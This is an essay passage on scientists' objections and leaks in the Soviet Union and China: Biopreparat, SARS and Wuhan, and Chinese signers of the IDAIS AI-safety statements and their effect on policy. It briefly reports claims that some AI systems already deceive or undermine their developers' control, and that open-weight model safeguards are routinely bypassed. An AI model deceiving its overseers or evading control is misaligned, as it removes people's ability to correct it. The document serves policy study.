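Most of the objections that insiders recall from the following years were practical. Alibek and Handelman (1999), in *Biohazard*, report that Gennady Lepyoshkin, Alibek's successor at Stepnogorsk, protested against testing a virus weapon there. "It's just too dangerous," he said. Alibek, by then second in command of Biopreparat, told him not to argue, and the test went ahead. Another official warned that foreign inspectors would never believe the cover stories, and Alibek sent him back to improve them. Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, told Alibek he knew that a draft reply to the American and British governments was false, but signed it anyway.

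Many scientists probably thought they were only keeping up with the United States, which KGB officers told them was still developing biological weapons. Leitenberg describes how American agencies had encouraged this belief. After the United States ended its programme in 1969, they used a double agent until mid-1971 to tell Soviet intelligence that the work was continuing in secret. His interviews with former Soviet officials convinced him that these false leaks did not affect the Soviet decision. In 1990 Alibek asked two intelligence generals for evidence of the American programme, and was shaken when they came back with a list of sites he already knew to be inactive.

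No one from Biopreparat defected in its first fifteen years. Melman had argued in 1958 that a secret shared by so many people could not last. If only 1,000 of Biopreparat's staff understood what it was for, and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of telling foreigners during those years, the chance that all of them would stay silent was about one in 23,000. For that chance to reach even 5 per cent, each person's chance of telling had to be no more than about 0.3 per cent. The number of people who knew is uncertain, and they did not act independently, but the programme is still strong evidence that a police state can keep a large secret.

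Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, revealed the programme in October 1989 (Zilinskas gives the date as March). Alibek had let him travel to Paris to look at equipment, and from there he went to Britain. Western governments had been slow to believe the programme existed. Davis recalls a senior British official who called the biological threat "nebulous" in 1979, the year anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a plant that grows bacteria for weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines.

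The defection also gave insiders a new argument. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB, wrote to Gorbachev recommending that the Soviet Union get rid of its production lines because the secret was out. Alibek agreed and took the idea to the minister responsible, who said, "It will never happen." In the spring of 1990 Alibek drafted a decree under which Biopreparat would stop all offensive work. It came back approved on 5 May with an added paragraph that ordered Biopreparat to keep its facilities ready for production. His superior was content and told Alibek, "Everyone gets to do what he wants to do." Alibek ordered the staff at Stepnogorsk to dismantle a test chamber, while a colleague authorised railway cars for mobile production plants.

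Alibek is the main witness to these events, and he wrote his account for American readers after defecting, but he does not portray himself as especially noble. He admits that he hoped to save the research by giving up some of the factories, and that Biopreparat could return to full capacity in three or four months as long as the strains were in storage.

Foreign pressure did not work quickly either. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow to close the programme. Gorbachev, who knew about it, repeatedly denied that it existed. The American and British governments kept Pasechnik's information from the public because, as a former American official told Alibek, they feared that a quarrel would weaken Gorbachev and endanger other arms agreements. Alibek thinks this let the programme continue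 for two more years.

In January 1991 a British and American team visited four Biopreparat sites, all chosen by Biopreparat. One was Pasechnik's old institute, which Biopreparat had already cleared of evidence. The army refused to open any of its own sites. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Alibek left for the United States that autumn, according to a presentation from the University of Maryland (2013). In September 1992 Russia promised to give foreigners access to the military laboratories, but talks on arranging the visits collapsed in 1996, and the three main laboratories were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Zilinskas had pointed out years earlier that the scientists who talked knew only about the civilian part of the programme, and that the military part was larger and more important.

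### A letter to Deng Xiaoping

On 3 March 1986 four Chinese scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, the country's paramount leader. Wang Ganchang was a nuclear physicist who had helped build China's bombs. Wang Daheng, Chen Fangyun and Yang Jiachi had worked on optics, radio tracking and satellite control for the missile and space programmes. Like Velikhov's committee, they were reacting to Star Wars, but they wanted China to develop more technology. They argued that the United States and western Europe were spending heavily on advanced research, and that China would fall permanently behind unless it worked in the same fields.

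According to Chinese accounts, one of Deng's sons-in-law, who worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, helped the letter reach Deng without passing through the ministries. Two days later, Deng wrote on it that the matter needed a quick decision. By November the government had approved what became the 863 programme, named after the year and month of the letter. The government set aside 10 billion yuan for biotechnology, space, information technology, lasers, automation, energy and new materials.

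Deng had been promoting science as a source of national strength since the late 1970s, so he needed little persuading. The letter probably affected the timing and the choice of fields more than the general direction. Foreigners learned about most of the programme from the Chinese government, which was proud of it.

### SARS in Beijing, 2003

In early April 2003 China's health minister said that SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, had infected 12 people in Beijing and killed three. Foreigners already knew that the disease had spread through southern China, but not how many people in the capital had it. Jiang Yanyong, a semi-retired surgeon at a military hospital and a member of the Communist Party, had heard from colleagues that another military hospital alone had 60 SARS patients, seven of whom had died.

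Jiang sent these figures to Chinese state television and to Phoenix, a broadcaster in Hong Kong, but neither used them. The letter then reached Time, which published his signed statement on 8 April. A World Health Organization (WHO) team in Beijing obtained permission to visit military hospitals. On 16 April it estimated that the city had 100 to 200 cases, when the official figure was 37. Time later reported that two hospitals had hidden patients from the team, one by driving them around in ambulances and the other by moving them to a hotel. On 20 April the government removed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing from their posts and raised the count to 339.

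Jiang suffered little for this at first. In 2004 he wrote to China's leaders, asking them to change their verdict on the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and the letter became public. The authorities then detained him for about seven weeks. They punished him more severely for sending his own leaders a political opinion than for giving an American magazine facts they had hidden.

### Doctors in Wuhan, 2020

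After SARS, the government built a computer system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to Beijing. This was a sensible answer to the problem Wintrobe describes, in which officials keep bad news from the ruler. But The New York Times later found that when patients in Wuhan fell ill with an unknown pneumonia in December 2019, local health officials told hospitals to clear such reports with them first.

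Zhang Jixian, a doctor at a provincial hospital, reported several suspicious cases through her superiors on 27 December. The provincial government later gave her an award. Ai Fen, the head of emergency medicine at Wuhan Central Hospital, received a laboratory report on 30 December that mentioned a SARS coronavirus. She circled the words in red and sent a picture to a former classmate. Doctors forwarded the picture to one another until it reached Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist at the same hospital as Ai, who warned former classmates in a private chat group. Others posted screenshots of his message.

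The hospital's disciplinary office reprimanded Ai severely. On 3 January police made Li sign a statement that he had spread falsehoods. He caught the disease, published the statement online at the end of January, and died on 7 February. After public anger, the central government sent investigators, and in March the Wuhan police withdrew their reprimand of Li and apologised.

HKS Student Policy Review credits Li with exposing the new disease, but he had only meant to warn colleagues and their families. Foreign specialists first heard of the outbreak from urgent notices that the Wuhan health authority had sent to its hospitals on 30 December. Someone leaked them, and a disease-alert mailing list circulated a translation within a day. On 11 January, the virologist Zhang Yongzhen let, without official permission, a colleague based in Australia post the virus's genetic sequence online. The authorities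 closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day.

The most important fact, that the disease spread from person to person, stayed hidden for longer. Doctors in Wuhan had strong reasons to suspect it by early January because their colleagues were falling ill. Until 20 January, three days before they sealed off the city, officials said there was no clear evidence of it. The reprimands had presumably made other doctors more cautious.

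Zhang Jixian and Li gave similar warnings, but the authorities rewarded Zhang, who had told her superiors, and reprimanded Li, who had told his peers. One would expect this difference from Kuran's argument about private letters and petitions.

### The cases compared

| Case | What they asked, and of whom | What followed | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists, 1952 | Beria to protect modern physics | No purge | Nothing at the time |
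| 297 scientists, 1955 | The Central Committee to drop Lysenko | He lost his post, then regained it | Little at the time |
| Velikhov, 1985–86 | Gorbachev to let foreigners monitor the test moratorium | American stations near the test site | No sign of tests during the moratorium |
| Alibek inside Biopreparat, 1990 | Gorbachev to end offensive work | A decree that contradicted itself | Nothing |
| Pasechnik and Alibek as defectors, 1989 and 1992 | Britain and the United States to listen | Private pressure, visits, a Russian admission | Much about the civilian part, little about the military part |
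| Four Chinese scientists, 1986 | Deng to fund advanced technology | The 863 programme | Mostly what the government announced |
| Jiang, 2003 | Broadcasters, then Time, to publish SARS figures | Dismissals and a ninefold higher count | Beijing was hiding cases |
| Li and Ai, 2019–20 | Colleagues to take care | Reprimands, later withdrawn in Li's case | Something from screenshots, more from leaked notices |

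Objections and requests did best when they served an aim the ruler already had. Any success can be explained this way afterwards, so the claim is useful only if the aim was visible beforehand, as it was in three cases. Stalin was building a hydrogen bomb before the physicists wrote to Beria, Gorbachev had stopped testing nine months before the Academy's agreement with the NRDC, and Deng had long been promoting technology. By contrast, the much larger petition against Lysenko in 1955 achieved less, and Khrushchev visibly favoured Lysenko. Sakharov's campaign also fits the pattern, because Khrushchev welcomed his article against American bombs but rejected his advice about Soviet ones.

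But rulers want several things at once. Gorbachev wanted good relations with the West, which the biological programme endangered, but he also needed the support of the army, which wanted to keep the programme. Knowing this in 1990 would not have been enough to predict what he would do with Alibek's decree. Scientists' influence also does not always lead to restraint, because some scientists are enthusiastic about technologies that others worry about. Deng's scientists and Ovchinnikov used their influence to get more technology, and in Ovchinnikov's case this led to a huge treaty violation.

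When a state was hiding something, outsiders learned the crucial facts from people who broke its rules, including Pasechnik, Alibek, Jiang and whoever leaked the notices in Wuhan. The chemist Vil Mirzayanov was another. *Post Soviet Sakharovs* (Waller, 2016) describes how he revealed Novichok, a secret Russian chemical weapons programme, in a Moscow newspaper in September 1992 and in later interviews. The security ministry arrested him, and he spent 11 days in prison before reformist politicians secured his release.

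Outside reporting restrained the two governments to very different degrees, however. The Chinese government changed course twelve days after Jiang's statement appeared, while Biopreparat continued for more than two years after Pasechnik reached Britain. Jiang's claim was public, and WHO doctors in the same city could visit the hospital he had named. SARS was also killing people in Beijing, so the leaders had their own reasons to want an accurate count. Pasechnik's claims stayed secret, and the Soviet Union could choose which buildings to show. Publicity might have forced Gorbachev to act sooner, or it might have helped the hardliners who tried to overthrow him in August 1991.

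The idea that approved scientists can open the way to physical inspection rests almost entirely on Velikhov's case. His access to Gorbachev clearly mattered, since the foreign ministry had refused the same proposal that the Academy accepted. But the seismometers went to a place where Gorbachev had stopped testing and wanted that known. Ovchinnikov, like Velikhov, was a vice-president of the Academy that invited the Americans, and it did nothing comparable for biological plants. Foreigners entered those only after a defector had described them, and Stepnogorsk was not among the four sites they saw in 1991. Inspections arranged by approved scientists can therefore confirm that a state is complying where it says it is, but they are much less useful for finding violations elsewhere.

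### Objections that left no record

These cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. Scientists whose advice a ruler took have reason to record it, as do their biographers, but someone who wrote a letter and received no reply may never have told anyone.

The distortion could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists make 100 private objections, of which 10 succeed. If 8 of the successes but only 9 of the 90 failures leave a record, historians will find 17 objections and conclude that nearly half of all objections succeeded, when only one in ten did.

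Leaks have a similar problem, because nobody outside hears of an informant whom the police caught in time. It is also hard to conclude that hidden violations come out through people who go outside, because historians can study only the violations that did come out. They can't study the ones a state still keeps hidden, or the ones that never happened because an adviser quietly talked a ruler out of them.

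Better archives would help with some of this, but hardly any exist for biological weapons. Zilinskas writes that all the Soviet documents on the offensive programme remain classified, although Leitenberg has used some Central Committee papers from its last years. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that the two men learned far more from interviews with former Soviet scientists and others than from declassified official records. People who had refused to join the programme, or left it early in disgust, would have had less to tell them.

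Public behaviour is no guide to private views. In August 1948 the physicist Sergei Vavilov, president of the Academy of Sciences, declared that Lysenko was scientifically correct and promised to eliminate his opponents' "reactionary" biology. His brother Nikolai, the country's leading geneticist, had died in prison five years before. In his diary, quoted in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*, Sergei wrote, "Everything is so sad and shameful." According to the same work, his public surrender let him handle the purge internally, so the Academy lost fewer staff than the universities.

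Yuli Khariton, still the Installation's scientific director, protested that the Black Sea experiment's gamma-ray measurement would let American laboratories work out the warhead's design, but Gorbachev went ahead anyway. Khariton had a point, since weapons designers at Livermore in California later found a design whose calculated radiation matched the measurement fairly well. Von Hippel learned of the protest in 1991, when he brought up the experiment while driving Khariton from the airport into New York.

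## What Chinese AI scientists have signed

Anyone can read what Chinese AI scientists have signed, whereas many Soviet objections stayed in closed archives or private memories for decades. Between October 2023 and April 2026, Chinese scientists and their Western colleagues issued five joint statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Some of the Chinese scientists also signed four wider appeals, and two spoke at an event on Capitol Hill in April 2026.

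### The five IDAIS statements

Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the internet company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the meetings, takes no money from companies' AI laboratories, according to IDAIS.

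The group met near Oxford in October 2023, shortly before a British government summit on AI safety. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints the statement, whose signers believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They asked governments to monitor large data centres, require independent audits and make developers register their most capable models, including open-source copies. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to satisfy regulators, during training and before release, that the systems would not cross certain "red lines". Governments would need to be able to shut down every copy of a system that crossed them. The signers also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

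They first defined the red lines when they met in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five. Under the first four, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. The fifth is that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four, since a system that can do this can also pass their tests. To enforce the red lines, the signers proposed that a country should have access to global markets only if its AI regulations passed an international audit.

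In Venice that September, they said more about enforcement. Gardels reproduces their recommendations, which include an international body to bring together national safety authorities. Developers of advanced systems would have to submit a *safety case*, an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause harm. The signers also wanted research into ways for one state to check another's claims, including its declarations of large training runs. These might include independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. If these methods worked, foreign governments would depend less on people inside the laboratories.

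The Venice signers also suggested that states could give AI engineers a personal duty to protect the public interest, like the duties of doctors and lawyers. This is the closest they came to discussing leaking. But a professional duty does not determine whom an engineer should tell, and doctors in Wuhan got into trouble for warning each other. The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London statements do not mention whistleblowers.

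The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai was about deception by AI systems. The signers wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their makers' efforts to control them, and gave examples. They asked governments to require safety evaluations and monitoring, and to agree on red lines that an international body could help verify. They also wanted developers to build systems safe by design instead of adding safeguards afterwards.

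In London in April 2026, the subject changed to AI-enabled attacks. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the statement in Chinese and English. The signers expected criminals, terrorists and other groups with few resources to acquire some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and thought biological misuse would follow soon after. They asked governments and developers to set thresholds above which a model would need testing and a delayed release, under a legal compact and not just voluntary promises. They mentioned loss of control only briefly, as a later risk. Governments can probably agree more easily about terrorists than about loss of control, because they don't have to admit that their own laboratories might be the danger.

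The statements are also meant for Chinese readers, unlike Sakharov's popular article of 1958, which reached only foreigners. The Chinese texts are no milder than the English ones. The Chinese version of the Oxford statement keeps the references to existential risk, monitoring data centres and shutting down dangerous systems. The London statement is slightly stronger in Chinese, where some damage is "hard to avoid" instead of "likely". The translators seem to have mistranslated the stakes, which are trillions of dollars and millions of lives in English but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese.

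### Who signed them

The organisers' lists give each signer's post. The table counts signers based in mainland China and puts each in one column, although several hold more than one post.

| Meeting | China-based signers | Academics | Former officials | State-backed institutes | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 13 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
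| Venice, September 2024 | 12 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 15 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| London, April 2026 | at least 2 | at least 2 | | | |

The Venice figure includes Zhang Ya-Qin, who is missing from one version of the list. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Yao and Zhang among the London signers.

The 44 signatures from the first four meetings came from only 25 people, six of whom work at Tsinghua. Yao and Zhang are the only two who signed every time. This small group is not a representative sample of Chinese AI researchers.

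No serving government official appears on the first four lists. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. So did Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. The signers from state-backed institutes include researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as well as two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology who signed in Shanghai.

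Several of the company signers run or help run businesses that build AI models. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, signed in Venice, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, signed in Shanghai. These signers have a commercial interest in AI, unlike the "disinterested scientists" who Gardels hoped would balance the influence of companies building AI for profit. That interest arguably makes their signatures more valuable, because they asked for rules that would restrict their own businesses.

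Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, three other leading Chinese developers, signed at the first four meetings. The lists don't show whether they declined, the organisers didn't invite them, or someone in the government or their own management advised against it. Not everyone who attended signed. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai meeting, which his laboratory helped to host, but the list includes only two of his researchers and not him.

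### Wider appeals and a visit to Capitol Hill

Chinese scientists had begun signing such texts before the first IDAIS meeting. In March 2023 Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) names Zeng among the first signers, along with Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan, both of Tsinghua. A later list in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* adds a research director at the Chinese company SenseTime and a research scientist at ByteDance.

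In September 2025 a campaign called on governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Zeng signed, as did BAAI, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Zhipu, under its new name, Z.ai. The campaign's list of individual signatories also includes Tang Jie, Zhan Xianyuan and BAAI's chairman, Huang Tiejun.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the Chinese scientists signed, warns that AI could worsen systematic human rights violations. The campaign's FAQ suggests banning the use of AI for mass surveillance and social scoring. Foreign critics often accuse the Chinese government of both, so a Chinese scientist who demanded this ban by name would be taking a political risk. The Chinese signers made no such demand. The campaign endorses no particular red line and notes that its FAQ may not reflect every signer's views. According to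 the campaign, all 193 members of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, have also adopted the principle that AI should not be used for these purposes, so a cautious signer could call it official policy.

The appeal has some politically awkward signatories, including Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, and the head of Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom. Chinese officials might have objected to these names if they had vetted the appeal line by line. More likely they gave the scientists some freedom to choose what to sign, although people who sign early cannot control who signs after them.

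The boldest appeal came a month later. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, it called for a prohibition on developing AI far more capable than people until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work was safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Yao and Zhang Peng signed, and Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also lists Zhang Ya-Qin. The demand for public support is notable from signers in a country whose citizens cannot vote out their government, though the text does not explain how to measure that support.

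The Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) checked eight AI companies for signatories. Across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 15 current employees had signed, but none of the leaders had. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed, while nobody at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud had. The American employees were dissenting in a familiar way, by publicly supporting a ban on something their employers were trying to build, whereas Zhang had no superior in the company to defy. One signature is too little to show that signers from Chinese companies tend to be leaders, and the ByteDance researcher who signed in 2023 is an exception, but the company signers at IDAIS were also mostly founders and senior managers.

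On 29 April 2026, ten days after the London meeting, Xue and Zeng spoke at an event on AI's existential risks that Senator Bernie Sanders chaired on Capitol Hill. The other speakers were Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Zeng said scientists had no "practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough" to avoid catastrophe. Xue complained that existing agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be.

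Xue spent much of his speech explaining Chinese policy. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that he described a system in which government and industry cooperate instead of treating each other as adversaries, and rules develop as officials learn. He proposed "safe zones" where Chinese and American researchers could work together on safety technology, common standards and monitoring. A Chinese diplomat could have given most of this speech. Zeng's warning was less diplomatic, but it applied equally to every country's laboratories.

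### How far the demands went beyond Chinese policy

Chinese officials also warned about uncontrolled AI during these years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) collects their statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is an American group that wants governments to jointly halt work on superintelligence, so it had a strong reason to look for encouraging quotations.

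In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button". The Oxford signers asked for much the same ability that October. The same month, the foreign ministry announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries". The day after the Shanghai meeting ended, the foreign ministry called for a widely recognised safety framework.

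The signers therefore agreed with their government that AI could escape control and that countries should cooperate to prevent it. They went beyond official policy mainly by proposing concrete obligations.

| Statement | Closest Chinese position at the time | What the signers added |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | General support for international governance | A halt to the largest training runs |
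| Oxford, October 2023 | People must be able to stop AI | Proof of safety during training, and a third of research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Talks on an institution within the United Nations | International audits, with market access at stake |
| Venice, September 2024 | The same | Ways for states to check each other's training runs |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | A widely recognised safety framework | Red lines that outsiders can verify |
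| Superintelligence, October 2025 | The same | A prohibition |
| London, April 2026 | The same | Legally required delays before releasing some models |

The proposal for international audits was probably the hardest for the Chinese government to accept, because foreigners would judge Chinese regulations and could shut Chinese companies out of foreign markets. None of the official statements that MIRI quotes accepts foreign inspection of China's AI rules or training runs, or a ban on superintelligence. MIRI would very likely have included such an offer if Chinese officials had made one. Xi Jinping called for measures to prevent loss of control in a July 2026 speech, but in the passages MIRI quotes, he doesn't commit to foreign inspection or a ban.

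The London request for delays could also hurt Chinese companies. The signers thought delays especially important for *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the model's internal numbers so that anyone can run or modify it. Nobody can recall these numbers once they are public. Chinese companies have released many of the leading open-weight models, so this recommendation comes closer than most to criticising what Chinese developers do. The signers also called current safeguards for such models fragile and said people routinely bypass them, but they did not name a company or a country.

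Scientists also sometimes used stronger language than officials. When Zeng briefed the Security Council in 2023, he said that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. In an interview in March 2024 he said that superintelligence would see people as people see ants. He did not lose his position over these remarks. In February 2026 the state-run English-language newspaper *China Daily* carried an interview, *Superintelligence development* (2026), in which a commentator from the Party's *People's Daily* asked him about the call for a prohibition.

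### Whether signing counts as dissent

The statements contain no leaked information. The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London texts do not identify any Chinese project or give an address, budget or test result from one. The Shanghai statement includes useful examples of how AI systems behave, but foreign governments cannot learn from them what any state is hiding. The signers also did not ask China to stop a particular programme or to slow down by itself, whereas Sakharov asked for both when he urged Khrushchev to hold off testing.

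A sceptic can reasonably argue that such statements are worthless as dissent, because the Chinese government could see what the scientists were doing and evidently did not mind. Senior officials met them in Beijing in March 2024 and, by the organisers' account, were enthusiastic about the red lines. A press report carried by Today in the Markets described the officials' presence as "tacit official endorsement". Three of the signers, Yao, Fu Ying and Xue, are among the leading figures in China's AI safety association, whose tasks include speaking for China abroad, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

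The statements also suit Chinese diplomacy. If American companies are ahead, a worldwide pause or ban would hold them back more than their Chinese rivals. Khrushchev similarly had an interest in condemning American nuclear tests after announcing a halt to his own. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), classes the Oxford and Beijing statements as *Track 2* diplomacy, in which scholars and former officials talk unofficially about what governments may negotiate later. Governments often tolerate such talks because they can learn what the other side might accept without making commitments of their own.

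Signing may also have required no risk or sacrifice from the scientists. A government that expects the United States to reject international audits can safely let its professors demand them. On this view, Zhang Peng could sign a call to prohibit superintelligence and keep building more capable models because he was confident that no prohibition would follow.

This argument proves that the statements are weak evidence of opposition, but not that the signers are insincere or don't want to change policy. Sakharov's first article against testing was also approved, yet it counted the victims of Soviet tests along with those of other countries' tests. The Chinese signers have likewise proposed general rules that would apply to Chinese companies.

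The early signatures are the best evidence of sincerity. Zeng signed the pause letter in March 2023, months before the ambassador's speech and the foreign ministry's initiative, so he could not have been following an announced government line, though he could have guessed that the government would tolerate his signing. He, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have since repeatedly signed texts on the subject that different organisations drafted. Someone who signed only to please a superior would have had little reason to sign so many.

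The meetings with officials are also easier to recognise as voice than the published texts. In Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. Unlike Sakharov, they could make a demand of their own government alongside foreign colleagues such as Bengio or Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner. Their colleagues' presence may have given the demand more weight or led officials to treat it as a matter of foreign relations.

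The five IDAIS statements are thus approved, mild forms of voice. Their signers asked for more than Chinese policy offered, but they did not oppose anything the Chinese government was known to be doing. Sakharov's 1958 article, taken alone, would fit almost the same description. Historians call him a dissenter from those years because he objected to planned Soviet tests after the article.

Nobody outside China can tell whether Yao, Xue or Zeng has taken a similar step. Lists of signatories would not include someone who had opposed a particular Chinese AI project in a private letter, and the letter's author would have good reason to keep quiet about it. A foreigner who had read everything Sakharov had published by 1961 would not have known about his note to Khrushchev.

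## Whether the statements have influenced Chinese policy

Chinese scientists can reach their leaders without signing a public statement. A university or think tank can send officials a confidential report, called a *neican* ("internal reference"), and a leader who finds it useful may write a comment on it, which ministries treat as an instruction. Deng wrote such a comment on the 1986 letter, and members of China's scientific academies can still write to the leadership directly. Foreigners rarely see these papers, so they must judge scientists' influence mainly from what the government publishes afterwards.

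The influence of expert committees is easier to trace. Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies, while company executives shape public debate less than they do in the United States. Xue Lan chaired the committee that advised the science ministry on AI governance, and Zeng Yi is a member. Executives can still get access to top leaders, though. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that DeepSeek's chief executive met both the premier and Xi in the weeks after the company released its R1 model in January 2025.

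The Politburo, the Party's 24 most senior officials, sometimes invites an expert to lecture at a study session. By mid-2025 it had held two sessions on AI. Gao Wen of Peking University led the first in 2018, and Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, led the second in April 2025. In 2021 Gao co-wrote a paper arguing that if an AI system could keep improving itself, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without countermeasures. Three months after his briefing, Zheng told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that such systems could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He had not spoken publicly on the subject before, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organisation.

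Outsiders see only summaries of these sessions, so they don't know whether either man raised the danger with the Politburo. Gao's paper came out three years after his lecture. Neither man signed any of the first four IDAIS statements, so the warnings foreigners usually read don't come from the two scientists known to have lectured the Politburo on AI.

The signers have also met senior officials. On 24 July 2025, during the Shanghai dialogue, Yao and Hinton met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) reports that Chen called AI a strategic priority and said it needed a governance framework. Hinton also met a vice minister of science. Hinton probably talked about loss of control, as he did in his speeches that week, but Concordia AI notes that the official accounts mention no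 specific risk. Chen is a former president of Tsinghua, so Yao may not have needed an international meeting to reach him.

### Official language since 2017

| Date | Official step | Joint statements by then |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | National plan for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI | None |
| September 2021 | Science ministry's committee: AI "always under human control" | None |
| October 2023 | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeats the phrase | Pause letter and extinction statement |
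| July 2024 | Party leaders call for oversight of AI safety | Oxford and Beijing added |
| April 2025 | Politburo session on AI's risks and uses | Venice added |
| September 2025 | Second AI Safety Governance Framework | Shanghai added |
| July 2026 | Xi: "forestall loss of control" | Superintelligence and London added |

The early entries are weaker commitments than they seem. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Sheehan thinks that when leaders called for "controllable" AI, they mostly had national security and sovereign control in mind. The July 2024 call is clearer because the Party put it in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety and the monitoring of biological hazards, and dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. However, the document's official explanation mentioned jobs and privacy but not the extreme risks that worry the IDAIS signers.

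In his speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, Xi asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control" (Xi 2026, *Full text*, official English text). Near the end he said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls the latter remark his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. He had raised the idea in January, at a Politburo session on future technologies in general.

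Arcesati thinks Xi may not have meant the same thing by human control as Western researchers do. An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal the day before had treated it more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power. Still, officials have continued in the same direction. In autumn, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a third version of the safety framework and a warning from the country's AI regulator about loss of control and AI-assisted biology.

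### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The signers' most concrete gain is an institution. Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023, and a group of well-connected Chinese experts wanted a counterpart. Singer and colleagues report that Chinese panellists welcomed the idea when Max Tegmark raised it at a Beijing conference in June 2024. They write that rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then founded their own institutes, and that people set up websites claiming to represent a Chinese national institute.

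The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in Paris in February 2025. Yao, Xue and Zeng are among its leading experts. Fu Ying is not listed on its website, but she announced it in Paris and described it in a newspaper article as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes. MIRI wrongly dates its founding to June 2025, after the Politburo's session on AI. The launch came two months before that session.

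CnAISDA has been weak within China. In mid-2025 it had no visible budget or staff of its own, whereas Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. It listed Tsinghua's address, and its website was only in English. It does not test AI models, though several of its member institutions do. Its Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of the order in its English name.

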